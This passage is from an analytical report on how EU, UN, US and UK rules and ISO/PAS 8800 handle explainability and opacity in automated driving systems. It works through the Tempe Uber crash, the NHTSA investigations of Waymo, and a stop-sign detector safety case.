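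The current consolidated text dates from 24 March 2026. It includes changes from *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026), which mainly concern automated valet parking. Until then, manufacturers could only use a small-series scheme, which allowed at most 1,500 registrations per vehicle type each year. The amendment sets the technical requirements for lifting that limit for cars that park themselves. These cars may drive at no more than 30 km/h and must avoid colliding with anyone or anything in their path. The manufacturer must also specify the "smallest relevant object", the smallest vulnerable road user the system can detect and react to. Testers place this object in up to eight positions, including behind a curve and at the top of a ramp.

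The manufacturer therefore has to declare a limit of its perception system, but that limit is defined by what the system can detect, not by who might be in a car park. An authority would have to make sure that the declared object is no larger than a crawling child.

### Eriksson's four kinds of opacity

*A Laboratory on the Road* (Eriksson, 2026) examines how the 2022 regulation handles systems whose behaviour nobody can fully inspect. It builds on the sociologist Jenna Burrell's 2016 distinction between three sources of opacity in algorithms: company secrecy, the observer's lack of technical skill, and machine-learning systems too large and too unlike human reasoning for even an expert to follow. Eriksson adds a fourth source, the behaviour that emerges when a system interacts with an open physical environment. Even if engineers understood a shuttle's detector perfectly, they could not be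 fully certain how the shuttle would behave among cyclists who react to it and to one another.

The regulation addresses secrecy by providing for confidential material to be inspected at the manufacturer's site. It addresses lack of skill by requiring assessors to be competent in two safety standards, ISO 26262 on faults and ISO/PAS 21448 on hazards that arise without a fault. It does not name machine learning among the required competences, although Fernández Llorca (2025) counts opacity and unpredictability among the features that distinguish AI from traditional vehicle technology.

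The regulation leaves the opacity of machine learning itself unchanged. Eriksson notes that scenario-based tests evaluate the behaviour of the whole system rather than the mechanisms of its components. The regulation limits the problem of open environments by tying approval to an ODD. It also relies on road tests and surveillance after the sale, which in Eriksson's view remove the boundary between testing and deployment. Eriksson concludes that the approval process never resolves the uncertainties, and that authorities and manufacturers instead keep adjusting the rules and the technology once vehicles are on the market, making the public test subjects in a growing experiment.

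Much in the regulation supports this. A manufacturer that departs from the standard scenario parameters must justify its own safety metrics with data that can be collected only once vehicles are in service. The yearly report must show that performance on the road is consistent with the assessment made before launch. Approval means that the remaining risk counts as acceptable for entry into service, but the manufacturer remains responsible for safety over the system's lifetime.

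In a footnote, the regulation suggests one death per ten million hours of operation as a possible criterion for overall safety. *Interpretation of EU Regulation 2022/1426* (Ciuffo, Dona and colleagues, 2024), the Commission's voluntary guidance, stresses that this is only an example and that manufacturers define their own criteria. A manufacturer that adopted this criterion would need about thirty million hours without a death to be 95% confident of meeting it, far more than any approval test could provide. A fleet of 1,500 shuttles, a full year's quota under the small-series scheme, would need about five and a half years to accumulate those hours if each shuttle ran ten hours a day.

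"Never" is still too strong. Approval does settle whether a shuttle stops for a dummy cyclist crossing at 15 km/h, and a shuttle that doesn't should fail. The manufacturer must also show, for each safety-relevant scenario, that the risk is no higher than with manually driven vehicles. Approval mostly leaves open the rare combinations of circumstances that nobody thought to test. Medicines have the same problem, because clinical trials are too small to reveal very rare side effects, so regulators have to keep monitoring drugs after launch. Eriksson's comparison with a laboratory does seem fair in one respect, since patients usually agree to take a drug, but nobody asks cyclists whether they want to share the road with a new shuttle.

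If authorities manage uncertainty after the launch, they need explanations more at that stage than at approval. In the yearly report, the manufacturer has to show that it has adequately dealt with any significant new safety problem, "and how". If it reported only that a retrained detector now recognises cyclists in similar recordings, the authority would not know whether the cause of the problem was gone. The regulation does not require the manufacturer to use an explanation method here, but a faithful one would help the authority most at this stage.

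### What the AI Act says about explanations

Article 13 of the AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to make them transparent enough for deployers, the organisations that use them, such as the operator of a shuttle service, to interpret the output and use it appropriately. The instructions for use must cover accuracy, known limitations and foreseeable circumstances in which the system may endanger people. They must also describe, "where applicable", the system's technical capability to provide information relevant to explaining its output. A provider whose system lacks this capability could argue that it has nothing to describe.

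Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions that a deployer bases on the output of a high-risk system. The right applies when the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on someone who considers it harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer must then give a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role in the decision-making procedure and of the main elements of the decision. A typical case is a bank rejecting a loan application based on an automated credit score. The right covers only the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as recruitment and credit scoring. Annex III also lists AI used as a safety component in managing road traffic, but Article 86 expressly excludes that entry.

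*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (European Parliament and Council, 2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, revised the Act in July 2026. It leaves the wording of both articles unchanged but postpones the duties for high-risk systems, including those in Article 13. These duties now apply from 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety laws. Article 86 has applied since August 2026, but it can hardly help anyone yet because the rules that classify Annex III systems as high-risk also start in December 2027.

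### Why neither article reaches a shuttle

The AI Act counts a shuttle's perception network as high-risk. Under Article 6(1), an AI system is high-risk if it is a safety component of a product covered by the EU laws in Annex I and the product needs a third-party assessment. Type approval is such an assessment. The omnibus narrowed the definition of a safety component, but it still includes any component whose failure endangers people, such as a network that could fail to detect cyclists.

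Annex I has two sections, however. Products in Section A, such as lifts and toys, must meet the Act's requirements directly. Section B lists the EU's main vehicle laws, including Regulation (EU) 2018/858 on type approval and Regulation (EU) 2019/2144 on general vehicle safety. The 2022 rules on automated driving are an implementing act under Regulation 2019/2144.

Under the new wording of Article 2(2), only Article 6(1), Article 60a on real-world testing, and Articles 102 to 112, which mostly amend other laws and contain transitional and review provisions, apply to high-risk systems in Section B products. Articles 13 and 86 are not included. The rules on regulatory sandboxes (supervised test environments) also apply, but only once vehicle law has taken up the Act's requirements.

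Article 13 may still affect vehicles indirectly. Article 109 adds a paragraph to the general vehicle safety regulation that requires the Commission to take Articles 8 to 15 of the AI Act (Chapter III, Section 2) into account when it adopts implementing acts on automated vehicles that concern AI safety components. Article 107 adds the same requirement for certain acts under the type-approval regulation. Both have applied since 27 July 2026, so the Commission did not yet have this duty when it adopted the parking amendment in March.

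"Take into account" is a weak instruction because the Commission must consider the requirements but need not copy them, and it has no deadline. A recital in the omnibus goes further, stating that the laws in Section B will "in due course" incorporate corresponding requirements, but recitals help courts interpret a law and create no duties of their own. The duty is much stricter for machinery, which the omnibus moved from Section A to Section B. The Commission must adopt machinery rules that reflect the Act's requirements, and these must apply by 2 August 2028.

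The new Article 60a lets member states allow road tests of AI-enabled vehicles to check whether they conform with Articles 8 to 15. A manufacturer could therefore test a shuttle against Article 13 even though the shuttle does not yet have to comply with it.

If the Commission copied Article 13 into the vehicle rules, manufacturers would have to disclose only somewhat more than they do now. They already have to give the operator a manual that describes the system's functions, its restrictions and what to do when it fails. Article 13 would add accuracy figures and a fuller account of known weaknesses. An operator who learned that the detector often misses cyclists against low sun could suspend the service when the sun is low. The public would gain no right to this information, because Article 13 requires it to be given only to deployers. Article 86 lies outside Articles 8 to 15, so the Commission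 has no duty even to consider it.

### A cyclist asks why the shuttle did not brake

In another invented case, an automated shuttle enters service in spring 2027 on a fixed route through a town. One clear afternoon, a cyclist crosses in front of it at 12 km/h, with nothing between them. The shuttle, travelling at 25 km/h, does not brake. The cyclist breaks a leg and wants to know why the shuttle did not brake.

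Under the 2022 regulation, the manufacturer has to notify the authorities immediately, and they can request the supporting data. Neither the manufacturer nor the authorities have to pass any of this on to the cyclist. The records might contain little explanation anyway. The regulation lists seventeen types of occurrence that the ADS must record, each with the time, the position, the software version and, "as appropriate", the reason. Camera images and detector scores are not on the list. Most of the occurrences are things the system did or detected, such as starting an emergency manoeuvre or detecting a collision. If the network never recognised the cyclist, there was no emergency manoeuvre to record, so the first relevant entry may be the collision.

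The public may not learn much either. The European Transport Safety Council's *Europe is driving blind into the era of assisted driving* calls for an EU agency to investigate serious collisions involving automated or assisted driving and publish its findings.

Article 86 of the AI Act would not help the cyclist even if Article 2(2) did not rule it out. Annex III does not list a shuttle's perception system among its uses, and the failure to brake could hardly be called a decision that the operator took based on the system's output. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the cyclist could request a copy of any stored images in which they are identifiable. The images might prove that the cyclist was in plain view, but they would not show how the network processed them. The GDPR also gives people a right to information about the logic behind certain automated decisions about them,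 but this right applies much more naturally to a rejected loan application than to a failure to detect a cyclist.

The new Product Liability Directive, Directive (EU) 2024/2853, comes closest to giving the cyclist a right to an answer. It applies to products that companies place on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, and it expressly treats software as a product. Under Article 9, a claimant who presents enough facts and evidence to make a compensation claim plausible can ask the court to order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence. The court must limit disclosure to what is necessary and proportionate and must protect trade secrets. An older shuttle would fall under the 1985 directive, which has no such rule, so the cyclist would depend on national procedure.

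In this case, the images and the injury should make the claim plausible. The cyclist could then request the logs, the test reports on crossing cyclists, the hazard analysis and any internal record of similar misses. The court can also require the manufacturer to present the evidence in an easily accessible and understandable form, if the cost and effort are proportionate. This is probably the closest thing to an explanation that an injured road user can get under EU law.

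But the duty covers evidence the defendant already has. A recital extends it to new documents that the defendant creates by compiling or classifying available evidence. Rerunning the detector on altered images to find out why it missed the cyclist would be a new investigation, and the directive does not appear to require one. If a supplier built the network and holds the training data, the cyclist could sue the supplier as well, since the directive also makes manufacturers of defective components liable.

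The cyclist can win without learning the reason. Article 10 requires the court to presume a defect if the defendant fails to disclose relevant evidence, or if the claimant shows that the product breaches mandatory safety requirements meant to prevent this kind of harm. The requirement to avoid hitting an unobstructed cyclist crossing at up to 15 km/h fits the case almost exactly. The manufacturer might reply that it used different parameters, which the regulation allows if the manufacturer documents them and shows that the vehicle is still safe.

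At 20 km/h, that requirement would not have covered the cyclist, who would have had a harder case. Article 10 also provides for a presumption when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that a defect is likely. The recitals cite machine learning as a source of such complexity and state that claimants need not explain how an AI system works to rely on this rule. The manufacturer can rebut the presumption, but may need to explain the miss to do so. The directive therefore gives manufacturers a financial reason to be able to explain their networks, although it does not oblige them to.

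Many such cases will never reach this stage. Type approval does not determine who pays after a crash, and an analysis published by Transportstyrelsen, the Swedish transport agency, concludes that countries also need their own rules on liability and vehicle use. In Germany, for example, the keeper of a motor vehicle is generally liable for injuries the vehicle causes, regardless of fault. The cyclist could receive compensation from the shuttle's insurer within months, without having to prove a defect or ask a court for the logs. The insurer could then request the evidence and try to recover the money from the manufacturer.

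## Explaining a crash: the Tempe collision and the demand for answers afterwards

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car with its ADS switched on struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents but cannot regulate, worked out to a tenth of a second what the software did before the impact. It did not establish why the software classified the woman as a vehicle and later as a bicycle. The missing explanation made little difference in this crash, because the fatal mistakes were mostly in rules that people had written.

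### The last six seconds

The car was a Volvo XC90 to which Uber had added a lidar, eight radars and eleven cameras. It was travelling at about 71 km/h on a dry, lit road, with an employee at the wheel to take over in an emergency. The woman crossed from the left, away from any marked crossing. Investigators reconstructed this sequence from the data that the ADS had recorded:

| Seconds before impact | Classification of the woman | Predicted path | Response of the ADS |
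|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle (by radar) | None | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object (by lidar, as in all later rows) | Stationary | None |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary | None |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left | None |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and unknown object | Alternates between stationary and along the left lane | None |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary | None |
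| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane | None |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane | Plans to steer around it |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Recognises an emergency, suppresses braking for one second |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Sounds an alert, plans a gradual slowdown |

The employee took the wheel 0.02 seconds before the impact, which happened at 63 km/h, and braked 0.7 seconds after it. The car had slowed slightly before the impact only because its route included a right turn at the next junction.

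Uber's software predicted an object's path from its class and its past positions. Each class had a typical goal, so the software generally predicted that a vehicle or bicycle in a lane would continue along it. Unknown objects had no goal and were treated as stationary. Whenever an object's class changed, the software stopped using its past positions. The woman was walking steadily across the road, but the software kept changing her class and losing the record of her movement. When a class lasted long enough for a new record to begin, the software combined a few tenths of a second of movement with the goal of a vehicle or bicycle, and predicted that she would travel along the left lane.

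A correct prediction would have left the car enough time to stop. Uber had limited automated braking to a deceleration of 7 m/s² and limited how fast that deceleration could increase to 5 m/s² per second. From 72 km/h, the car would have travelled about 26 metres while the braking built up and another 16 before stopping, 42 metres in all. At 3.9 seconds before impact, it was 74 metres away.

By 1.2 seconds before impact, the car could no longer avoid her within those limits. Uber's design then suppressed braking for one second to give the software time to check the hazard and look for another path, or the employee time to take over. Uber told investigators that it feared false alarms, which would have made the car brake or swerve violently for no reason. The system did not alert the employee when this second began. If the car still could not avoid the collision after that second, the software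 would only sound an alert and slow the car gradually. Uber had not designed it to brake hard just to make an unavoidable impact less severe.

Removing the one-second delay alone would have helped little. A rough calculation from the recorded speeds suggests that braking from 1.2 seconds before the crash, within Uber's original limits, would have reduced the impact speed only to about 56 km/h. If the braking had built up four times as fast, which Uber allowed after the crash, the impact speed would have been about 37 km/h by the same calculation.

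The design relied on an attentive operator, but the operator was streaming a television show on a phone and looked down from about six seconds until one second before the impact. NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the collision or reduce its severity. Uber had also set Volvo's own automatic emergency braking to switch off whenever the ADS was on. Volvo later simulated its braking system with twenty variations of the pedestrian's movement. The car avoided her in seventeen and hit her at less than 16 km/h in the other three, although the simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly.

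### What the logs could not supply

The logs recorded the times, labels, predicted paths and speeds. Investigators also needed to know Uber's design rules to understand why the system treated a moving object as stationary after giving it a new label, and why the car waited a second before responding. They also asked Uber for a playback of the sensor data. According to the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, the group that examined the ADS consisted of one NTSB investigator, the chief of staff of Uber's self-driving unit and a technical adviser from Volvo.

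Investigators could check Uber's data on the car's speed and movement against data from Volvo's built-in recorders, and the two sets agreed. But Volvo's recorders stored nothing about how Uber's software had classified the woman, so the most important columns of the table come from Uber's data alone.

In its final report, NTSB says the software never classified her as a pedestrian because she was crossing away from a marked crossing and the design did not consider jaywalkers. This fits poorly with NTSB's explanation elsewhere in the report that the software could predict such a crossing for someone it continually classified as a pedestrian, so that label must have been available away from marked crossings too. The rule about crossings explains why the software would not have given her the goal of crossing the road, but not why the classifier output "bicycle" at 2.5 seconds and "unknown object"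 a second later for the same woman with the same bicycle.

A local explanation of those outputs might have pointed to the bicycle, or to the angle from which the lidar scanned her. Investigators did not need one to recommend improvements. The NTSB's six recommendations concern safety assessments, testing permits and Uber's safety management. Uber changed its software to keep an object's past positions when its label changes, removed the one-second delay, allowed hard braking to soften an unavoidable impact and left Volvo's emergency braking on. These changes make the car less dependent on the correct label, so they help regardless of why a label is wrong. Retraining the classifier on people pushing bicycles would have been a narrower fix, because the classifier might also give unstable labels to someone in a wheelchair.

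Uber then ran the sensor data from the crash through its September 2018 software. It reported that the new version classified the woman correctly from about 88 metres away and would have started braking more than four seconds before the original time of impact. The result is encouraging, but it can't show which change made the difference. Because the new version classified her correctly, something besides the rule about past positions must have improved. It is unknown whether that rule alone would have saved her if the software had kept changing its label for her.

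Tempe was also easier to investigate from logs than many crashes would be, because the sensors detected the woman for more than five seconds and each error was logged. In the invented case of the pedestrian behind the van, the detector discarded its only evidence of the pedestrian, which had a score of 0.17. The log would contain no sequence of labels to reconstruct, so investigators would have to examine the network itself almost immediately.

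### What Molly's family would want to know

The "Molly problem", in which an empty self-driving car hits a girl and nobody sees it, comes from a focus group of the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency for communications technology. The group worked from January 2020 to September 2022 and had more than 350 participants. ITU's *Automotive Artificial Intelligence Explainability and Standards for Connected, Cooperative, Automated Mobility (CCAM)* (2023), a presentation by the group's chair, includes a survey of what people would expect the software to recall. The Tempe data can answer every question in it:

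| What the software should recall | Share who expected it | Answer in Tempe |
|---|---|---|
| Time and place of the collision | 99% each | 9:58 p.m., North Mill Avenue |
| Speed at the collision | 98% | 63 km/h |
| Whether and when it detected the person | 96% each | Yes, 5.6 seconds before impact |
| Whether and when it detected a human | 91% and 90% | Never |
| When it identified the risk of a collision | 93% | 1.2 seconds before impact |
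| Whether it acted to reduce the risk, when and how | 97%, 98% and 96% | It planned a gradual slowdown 0.2 seconds before impact, which may not have begun |

The focus group called this explainability, but all the answers are records of events, and none of them explains why the software never detected a human. The records would still be very useful to a family without witnesses, because they would show whether the car failed to detect Molly or detected her and failed to respond. A lawyer or an engineer would act differently in each case.

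On 17 October 2022 the group proposed an ITU recommendation, a technical standard that countries and companies may adopt voluntarily. Every ADS would convert its picture of the surroundings into a common format and pass it to a separate safety assessment system, in the vehicle or elsewhere. The data would include each object's position, speed, classification and confidence. Investigators could then read the records of different makes without asking each manufacturer for a playback. The group left for future work the measures and thresholds for judging whether an ADS had behaved dangerously. In March 2023 the chair was still presenting the specification as a proposal, and it is unclear whether ITU adopted it.

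### The case for explaining specific decisions

The ITF goes further in its 2025 recommendations and advises designers to build AI systems that explain how specific decisions follow from specific inputs. In Tempe, such an explanation would have included how the system got from the lidar's measurements to the label "bicycle".

ITF wants explanations because they ensure that "identified risks do not resurface". It distinguishes systems that recover after a failure from those that improve because of it, and notes that recovery is of little use if it restores the conditions that allowed a crash. Engineers have to find the cause of a failure to improve the system. One of ITF's four main questions for assessing an automated vehicle is therefore whether the cause of an accident can be identified. The others concern normal driving, unfamiliar situations and safe fallback manoeuvres.

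"Ensure" is too strong, because an engineer can know exactly why a detector missed someone and still retrain it badly, and Uber made useful repairs without knowing why its classifier failed. But the advice is sound when no rule outside the network can compensate for the error. For example, if a car has only cameras and its detector misses half-hidden people, engineers need to know why it misses them to choose new training data sensibly.

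The same reasoning supports ITF's preference for models that are interpretable by design, since engineers could then look for the cause of a crash in the model itself. Elsewhere in its report, however, ITF accepts that the reason for a harmful decision may be impossible to discover, and suggests that authorities treat explainability as one part of a broader system of accountability rather than the central one. That system should let people identify and correct harmful outcomes quickly, and authorities can begin by requiring companies to report incidents.

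ITF would make these reports mandatory, including for disengagements of an ADS during testing, and would have companies report the distances and environments driven so that authorities can calculate rates. Companies have little incentive to volunteer such data because established firms want to protect their market position and start-ups their competitive edge. ITF expects trade secrets to be a smaller legal obstacle when companies report to an authority than when they share data with competitors. It also finds a stronger case for sharing observations, such as laser scans of a street, than for sharing what a company has inferred or built from them. A detailed explanation of a network's output would reveal some of what the company has built, so companies will probably resist publishing one even if they show it to an investigator.

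The United Kingdom has given investigators a legal basis for seeking answers after a crash. After three rounds of consultation, the Law Commission of England and Wales and the Scottish Law Commission recommended in 2022 that an "authorised self-driving entity" should be responsible for how each self-driving vehicle drives. The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 adopted this recommendation. It also provides for inspectors who investigate incidents to reduce future risk rather than to assign blame, and makes it an offence for the entity to withhold or falsify certain safety information. The government's Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation had included explainability in its 2022 advice on self-driving vehicles, alongside safety, privacy and fairness. The threat of prosecution will produce logs and test results, but a company cannot disclose the reason for a network's output if it doesn't know it,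 so somebody still has to investigate.

### What the US regulator asked Waymo

A recent American investigation shows what an authority demands when it can compel an answer. NHTSA opened the investigation on 17 October 2025, after media reports that a Waymo robotaxi had driven around a school bus while children were getting off (NHTSA, *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus*, 2025). On 3 December it sent Waymo detailed questions (NHTSA, *Information Request ID PE25013-1*, 2025). If Waymo did not answer fully, it could be fined up to $27,874 per violation per day.

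For each incident, NHTSA wanted video from at least 30 seconds before the possible violation to 30 seconds after it, synchronised with the paths the ADS had planned and the movements it had predicted for other road users. Waymo also had to give "a brief explanation" of the decision-making that led to each collision or possible violation. If the video did not make the behaviour fully interpretable, Waymo had to add views of the perception, planning or other elements that had influenced the decision. NHTSA also asked about Waymo's general approach to detecting stopped school buses, and about the causes and failure mechanisms.

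This comes much closer to a duty to explain than anything in the UN rules, and it concerns specific decisions, as ITF recommends. But a company could probably comply with an account like the one from Tempe, which identifies the component that failed and the rule that turned its output into an action. NHTSA did not ask which parts of an image had determined a network's output.

Waymo gave such an account a week later, in the form published as NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Waymo had designed its vehicles to avoid blocking priority vehicles, including school buses. An August 2025 software release changed how the ADS predicted other road users' intentions. After that, the ADS sometimes classified a Waymo stopped for a school bus as being in the way, and drove on while the bus's red lights were still flashing. Waymo changed the software so that staying stopped took priority.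 It did not explain why the new prediction method produced this error, and left the form's separate field for the cause blank.

As in Tempe, the company could change a rule without explaining the model whose output the rule used, but this time the change may not have been enough. NHTSA announced on 9 November 2026 that most of the incidents happened after Waymo said it had finished installing the update (Claims Journal, *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations*, 2026). The agency is now examining 2,895 vehicles to find out whether the update was adequate and what caused the later incidents.

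Some of these incidents may have had a different cause. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report, describes one in Austin, Texas, on 12 January 2026. An empty Waymo stopped for a school bus with its red lights flashing and both stop arms extended. The ADS then sent a remote assistance worker in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The worker answered "No", and the car drove past the bus.

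The wrong answer explains why the car moved, but not why the ADS needed an answer in clear daylight. Its network may have failed to recognise the signals, in which case engineers would have to examine the network. Or Waymo's design may have called for human confirmation even when the network had recognised them, in which case engineers would have to examine the procedure and the worker's view of the scene. The stored detections and the design rules should be enough to show which happened. Investigators would need an explanation of the network's output only if it had failed to recognise the signals.

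Another investigation comes closer to the Molly problem. According to NHTSA's *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026), a Waymo with no safety operator hit a child who ran out from behind a double-parked SUV in Santa Monica, California, on 23 January 2026. Waymo reported minor injuries. Unlike Molly, the child had other children and a crossing guard nearby. NHTSA is asking whether the car was cautious enough for a school at drop-off time. That question concerns the car's speed and intended behaviour, so it would remain even if detection were perfect. NHTSA also asked how Waymo's vehicles detect and classify children. The public copy of Waymo's reply shows the questions, but the answers appear to have been redacted, so the public cannot judge any explanation NHTSA may have received.

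### The same crash with an end-to-end model

If the car in Tempe had used an end-to-end model without intermediate outputs, the columns for classification and predicted path would be empty. Investigators would still have the sensor recordings, the speed and the video of the employee. They could see that the lidar had picked up the woman in time and that the car drove on, but not whether the network had detected her. They also could not find the rule that discarded her past positions, because an end-to-end model needs no such rule.

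A model that also output objects and predicted movements would fill the log's columns again, but an entry such as "bicycle, left lane" might not have influenced the braking. In Uber's software, a label affected the predicted path through a written rule, so investigators could trace its effects.

Investigators could instead rerun the model on the stored data with the bicycle removed, or with the woman one metre further into the road, and see whether it braked. Uber's rerun shows that a company can replay a crash, but Uber had a test car's full sensor data, which a DSSAD may not keep. A company would also have to preserve the software version that was driving and let someone independent choose what to change.

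NHTSA's request for planned paths and predicted movements can be met in full only if the ADS produces both. A company whose model produces no predictions for other road users could truthfully answer that it has none. An authority that wants this evidence would have to make such predictions a requirement before the vehicle goes into service, and require some proof that the planned path depends on them.

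## ISO/PAS 8800 applied to a stop-sign detector

The UN and EU rules leave it to manufacturers to argue that their systems are safe, and many base that argument on voluntary standards from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). The newest of these for AI in road vehicles, ISO/PAS 8800, includes explanation methods among the measures a manufacturer may choose but does not appear to require any of them. In a worked example, the British Standards Institution (BSI) makes a complete safety argument for a stop-sign detector without explaining what the detector responds to.

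### Three standards for one detector

A car can miss a stop sign because of a fault, such as a programming mistake or a damaged memory cell that corrupts the detector's output. ISO 26262 covers these faults. A car can also miss the sign when everything works as designed, because low sun shines into the camera and the detector cannot cope with glare. ISO 21448, often called SOTIF (safety of the intended functionality), covers this case. It calls the detector's weakness a functional insufficiency and the low sun that exposes it a triggering condition. ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), extends both standards to AI. Under it, an engineer would also have to examine whether the training images contained enough glare.

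A hazard that gets the lowest rating under one standard can still need further analysis under another. ISO 26262 rates a hazard by how severe the harm could be, how often the situation arises and how well people can control it. The rating is a safety level from A to D, or "QM", which means that ordinary quality management is enough. Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues (2026), in *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features*, describe a hands-off driving feature whose perception software wrongly classifies the road as suitable. They rated this hazard QM because the driver remains responsible for the car. Their SOTIF analysis of the same event found that it could cause severe injuries and was not simple to control, so it needed further risk assessment. They conclude that engineers should still analyse an AI component when it is rated QM.

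ISO/PAS 8800 applies to models whose inferences people have not completely defined. According to *What's Really Different with AI?* (Nolte, Salem et al., 2025), this includes all machine learning but excludes software that only follows predefined rules. In Autoware, the detector BEVDet would therefore count as an AI model, but the obstacle-stop module would not.

The specification also models how AI errors arise. A triggering condition activates a fault or functional insufficiency, which causes an AI error that can spread through the system. In the stop-sign case, low sun activates the detector's weakness to glare, and the detector outputs no box. The planner then has no sign on its list, so the car drives through the junction without stopping.

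ISO/PAS 8800 does not specify how well a stop-sign detector must perform. According to its introduction, "it is not possible to provide detailed requirements" for reaching an acceptably low risk, because AI has so many applications and changes so quickly. Each project therefore has to build its own assurance argument, also called a safety case. Joyce, Ghahremani and colleagues (2025) write in *Why ISO/PAS 8800 is pivotal across all technology sectors including aerospace* that confidence in a trained model depends heavily on how well people test it, because no detailed specification determines what the model does.

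### Three requirements for the detector

Richard Hawkins, a safety-case specialist at the University of York, wrote the BSI example. He sits on the British committee that mirrors the ISO group behind the specification. *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components* (Hawkins, 2025) describes a detector that finds traffic signs in the images from one video camera, draws a box around each sign and labels it. Other software combines these results with data from other sources and decides what the car should do.

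ISO/PAS 8800 leaves the hazard analysis of the whole vehicle to other standards, so the example starts from a limit that such an analysis has already set, a permissible number of missed stop signs per 1,000 miles. Engineers then consider how many signs the car will meet, how many frames the decision software needs and how much distance the car needs to stop comfortably on a bad road. They arrive at three requirements:

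- The detector must correctly detect a stop sign on the car's planned path in 95% of the frames in which the sign is within 80 metres.
- Where no stop sign exists, it "shall not detect a stop sign with a probability > 99% per frame".
- It must place a stop sign within 1.2 metres of its true position.

The second requirement presumably means that the detector must avoid a false detection in more than 99% of frames. Read literally, it could permit false detections in almost every frame, so a real project would have to reword it. Even under the stricter reading, a camera that takes ten frames a second could produce a false stop sign every ten seconds on average. The decision software therefore can't brake after only one detection. If it waited for three detections in five frames, and false detections were independent of one another, about one in 100,000 sets of five frames would trigger a false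 stop.

*Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) criticises ISO/PAS 8800 for assuming that the acceptable risk for the whole vehicle has already been broken down into error rates for the AI component. It argues that nobody has done this for cars that drive themselves but may ask a person to take over. Nolte and colleagues also want a clearer connection between the vehicle and component levels. The stop-sign example illustrates the problem, because converting missed signs per 1,000 miles into a percentage of frames requires an assumption about how errors occur.

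### What 95% of frames means for one stop sign

Suppose a car approaches a stop sign at 50 km/h with a camera that takes ten frames a second. If it brakes comfortably, at 3 m/s², it needs about 32 metres to stop. That leaves 48 of the 80 metres, or about 34 frames, in which to detect the sign. If errors are independent, the chance of missing the sign in all of n frames is 0.05ⁿ. If a condition such as glare spoils either every frame or none, the chance is still 5%, however many frames there are.

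| Frames | Chance of missing the sign in all of them, with independent errors | The same chance if one condition spoils all the frames |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 20 | 1 in 20 |
| 3 | 1 in 8,000 | 1 in 20 |
| 5 | 1 in 3.2 million | 1 in 20 |
| 34 | Less than 1 in 10⁴⁴ | 1 in 20 |

Errors in successive frames are rarely independent, because the sun, the sign and the camera barely change in a tenth of a second, and a sticker on the sign stays there for the whole approach. For most detectors, the true chance will lie between the two columns, but we can't calculate where from the 95% figure alone.

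A less extreme case is more worrying because it looks ordinary. If low sun blinds the detector throughout one approach in a hundred, and it detects the sign in 96% of frames on all the others, its overall rate is 0.99 × 96%, or just over 95%, which meets the requirement. The detector would almost never miss a sign entirely on the other approaches, but it would miss every sign with the low sun behind it. A car that comes to 200 stop signs in 1,000 miles would drive through two of them.

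Engineers can avoid this mistake without explaining the network. They can set the limit per approach rather than per frame, and report separate results for approaches with glare. But to separate those results, they first have to suspect that glare matters.

### From requirements to training images

Hawkins lists six features that the detector must cope with. Rain and fog each have four levels, glare has four settings (none and three angles), and ambient light, sign obstruction and sign damage have three each. These make 1,728 combinations, some of them unrealistic.

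The example also translates the three safety requirements into a single score that engineers can use in training, a mean average precision (mAP) of at least 0.90. To compute the average precision for one kind of sign, engineers lower the detector's cut-off step by step. The detector then finds a larger share of the real signs (recall, r), but usually a smaller share of its detections are correct (precision, p). A detection counts as correct only if its box overlaps sufficiently with the box a person drew. Average precision is the area under the resulting curve,

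AP = ∫₀¹ p(r) dr

and mAP is the mean of such values, for example over several kinds of sign.

A score of 0.90 does not guarantee that the detector meets the first safety requirement. If it finds 90% of stop signs without false detections and never finds the rest, its average precision is exactly 0.90, but it falls short of the required 95%. Hawkins states that engineers must justify the threshold against all three safety requirements, but the example outlines that justification only for the sign's position, where they have to convert distances in the image into metres.

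A second machine-learning requirement extends the 0.90 threshold to the six features and their ranges. An assessor should ask whether the detector must reach 0.90 under each condition or only on average across them, because the detector that low sun blinds would fail under the first reading but could pass under the second.

The data must meet five requirements. The images must resemble those from the car's camera, the signs must be ones found on UK roads, each box must contain the whole sign even if something partly hides it, every type of sign must have the same number of samples, and the data must cover every viable combination of the six features. The available data consist of about 52,000 images of 43 types of German road sign. The engineers remove signs that do not apply in the UK, merge rare warnings about particular animals into one class and discard surplus speed-limit signs.

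The last data requirement is by far the hardest to meet. If the 52,000 images are divided equally, each type of sign gets about 1,200, fewer than the 1,728 combinations. The engineers find too few images with heavy rain and fill the gaps with synthetic ones, using simple mathematical models for fog and generative AI for glare and rain. People check a random sample of the generated images for relevance and accuracy. But synthetic glare has the same weakness as rendered pedestrians, so a detector that works in synthetic glare may still fail in real glare at sunset.

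### Training, testing and the finished argument

The engineers start with a network previously used in an automated truck and retrain it on the new images. They produce many candidate models and keep those that meet both machine-learning requirements on internal test data. From these, they choose the model with the best trade-off between missed signs and false detections. They record their choices and reasons in a log.

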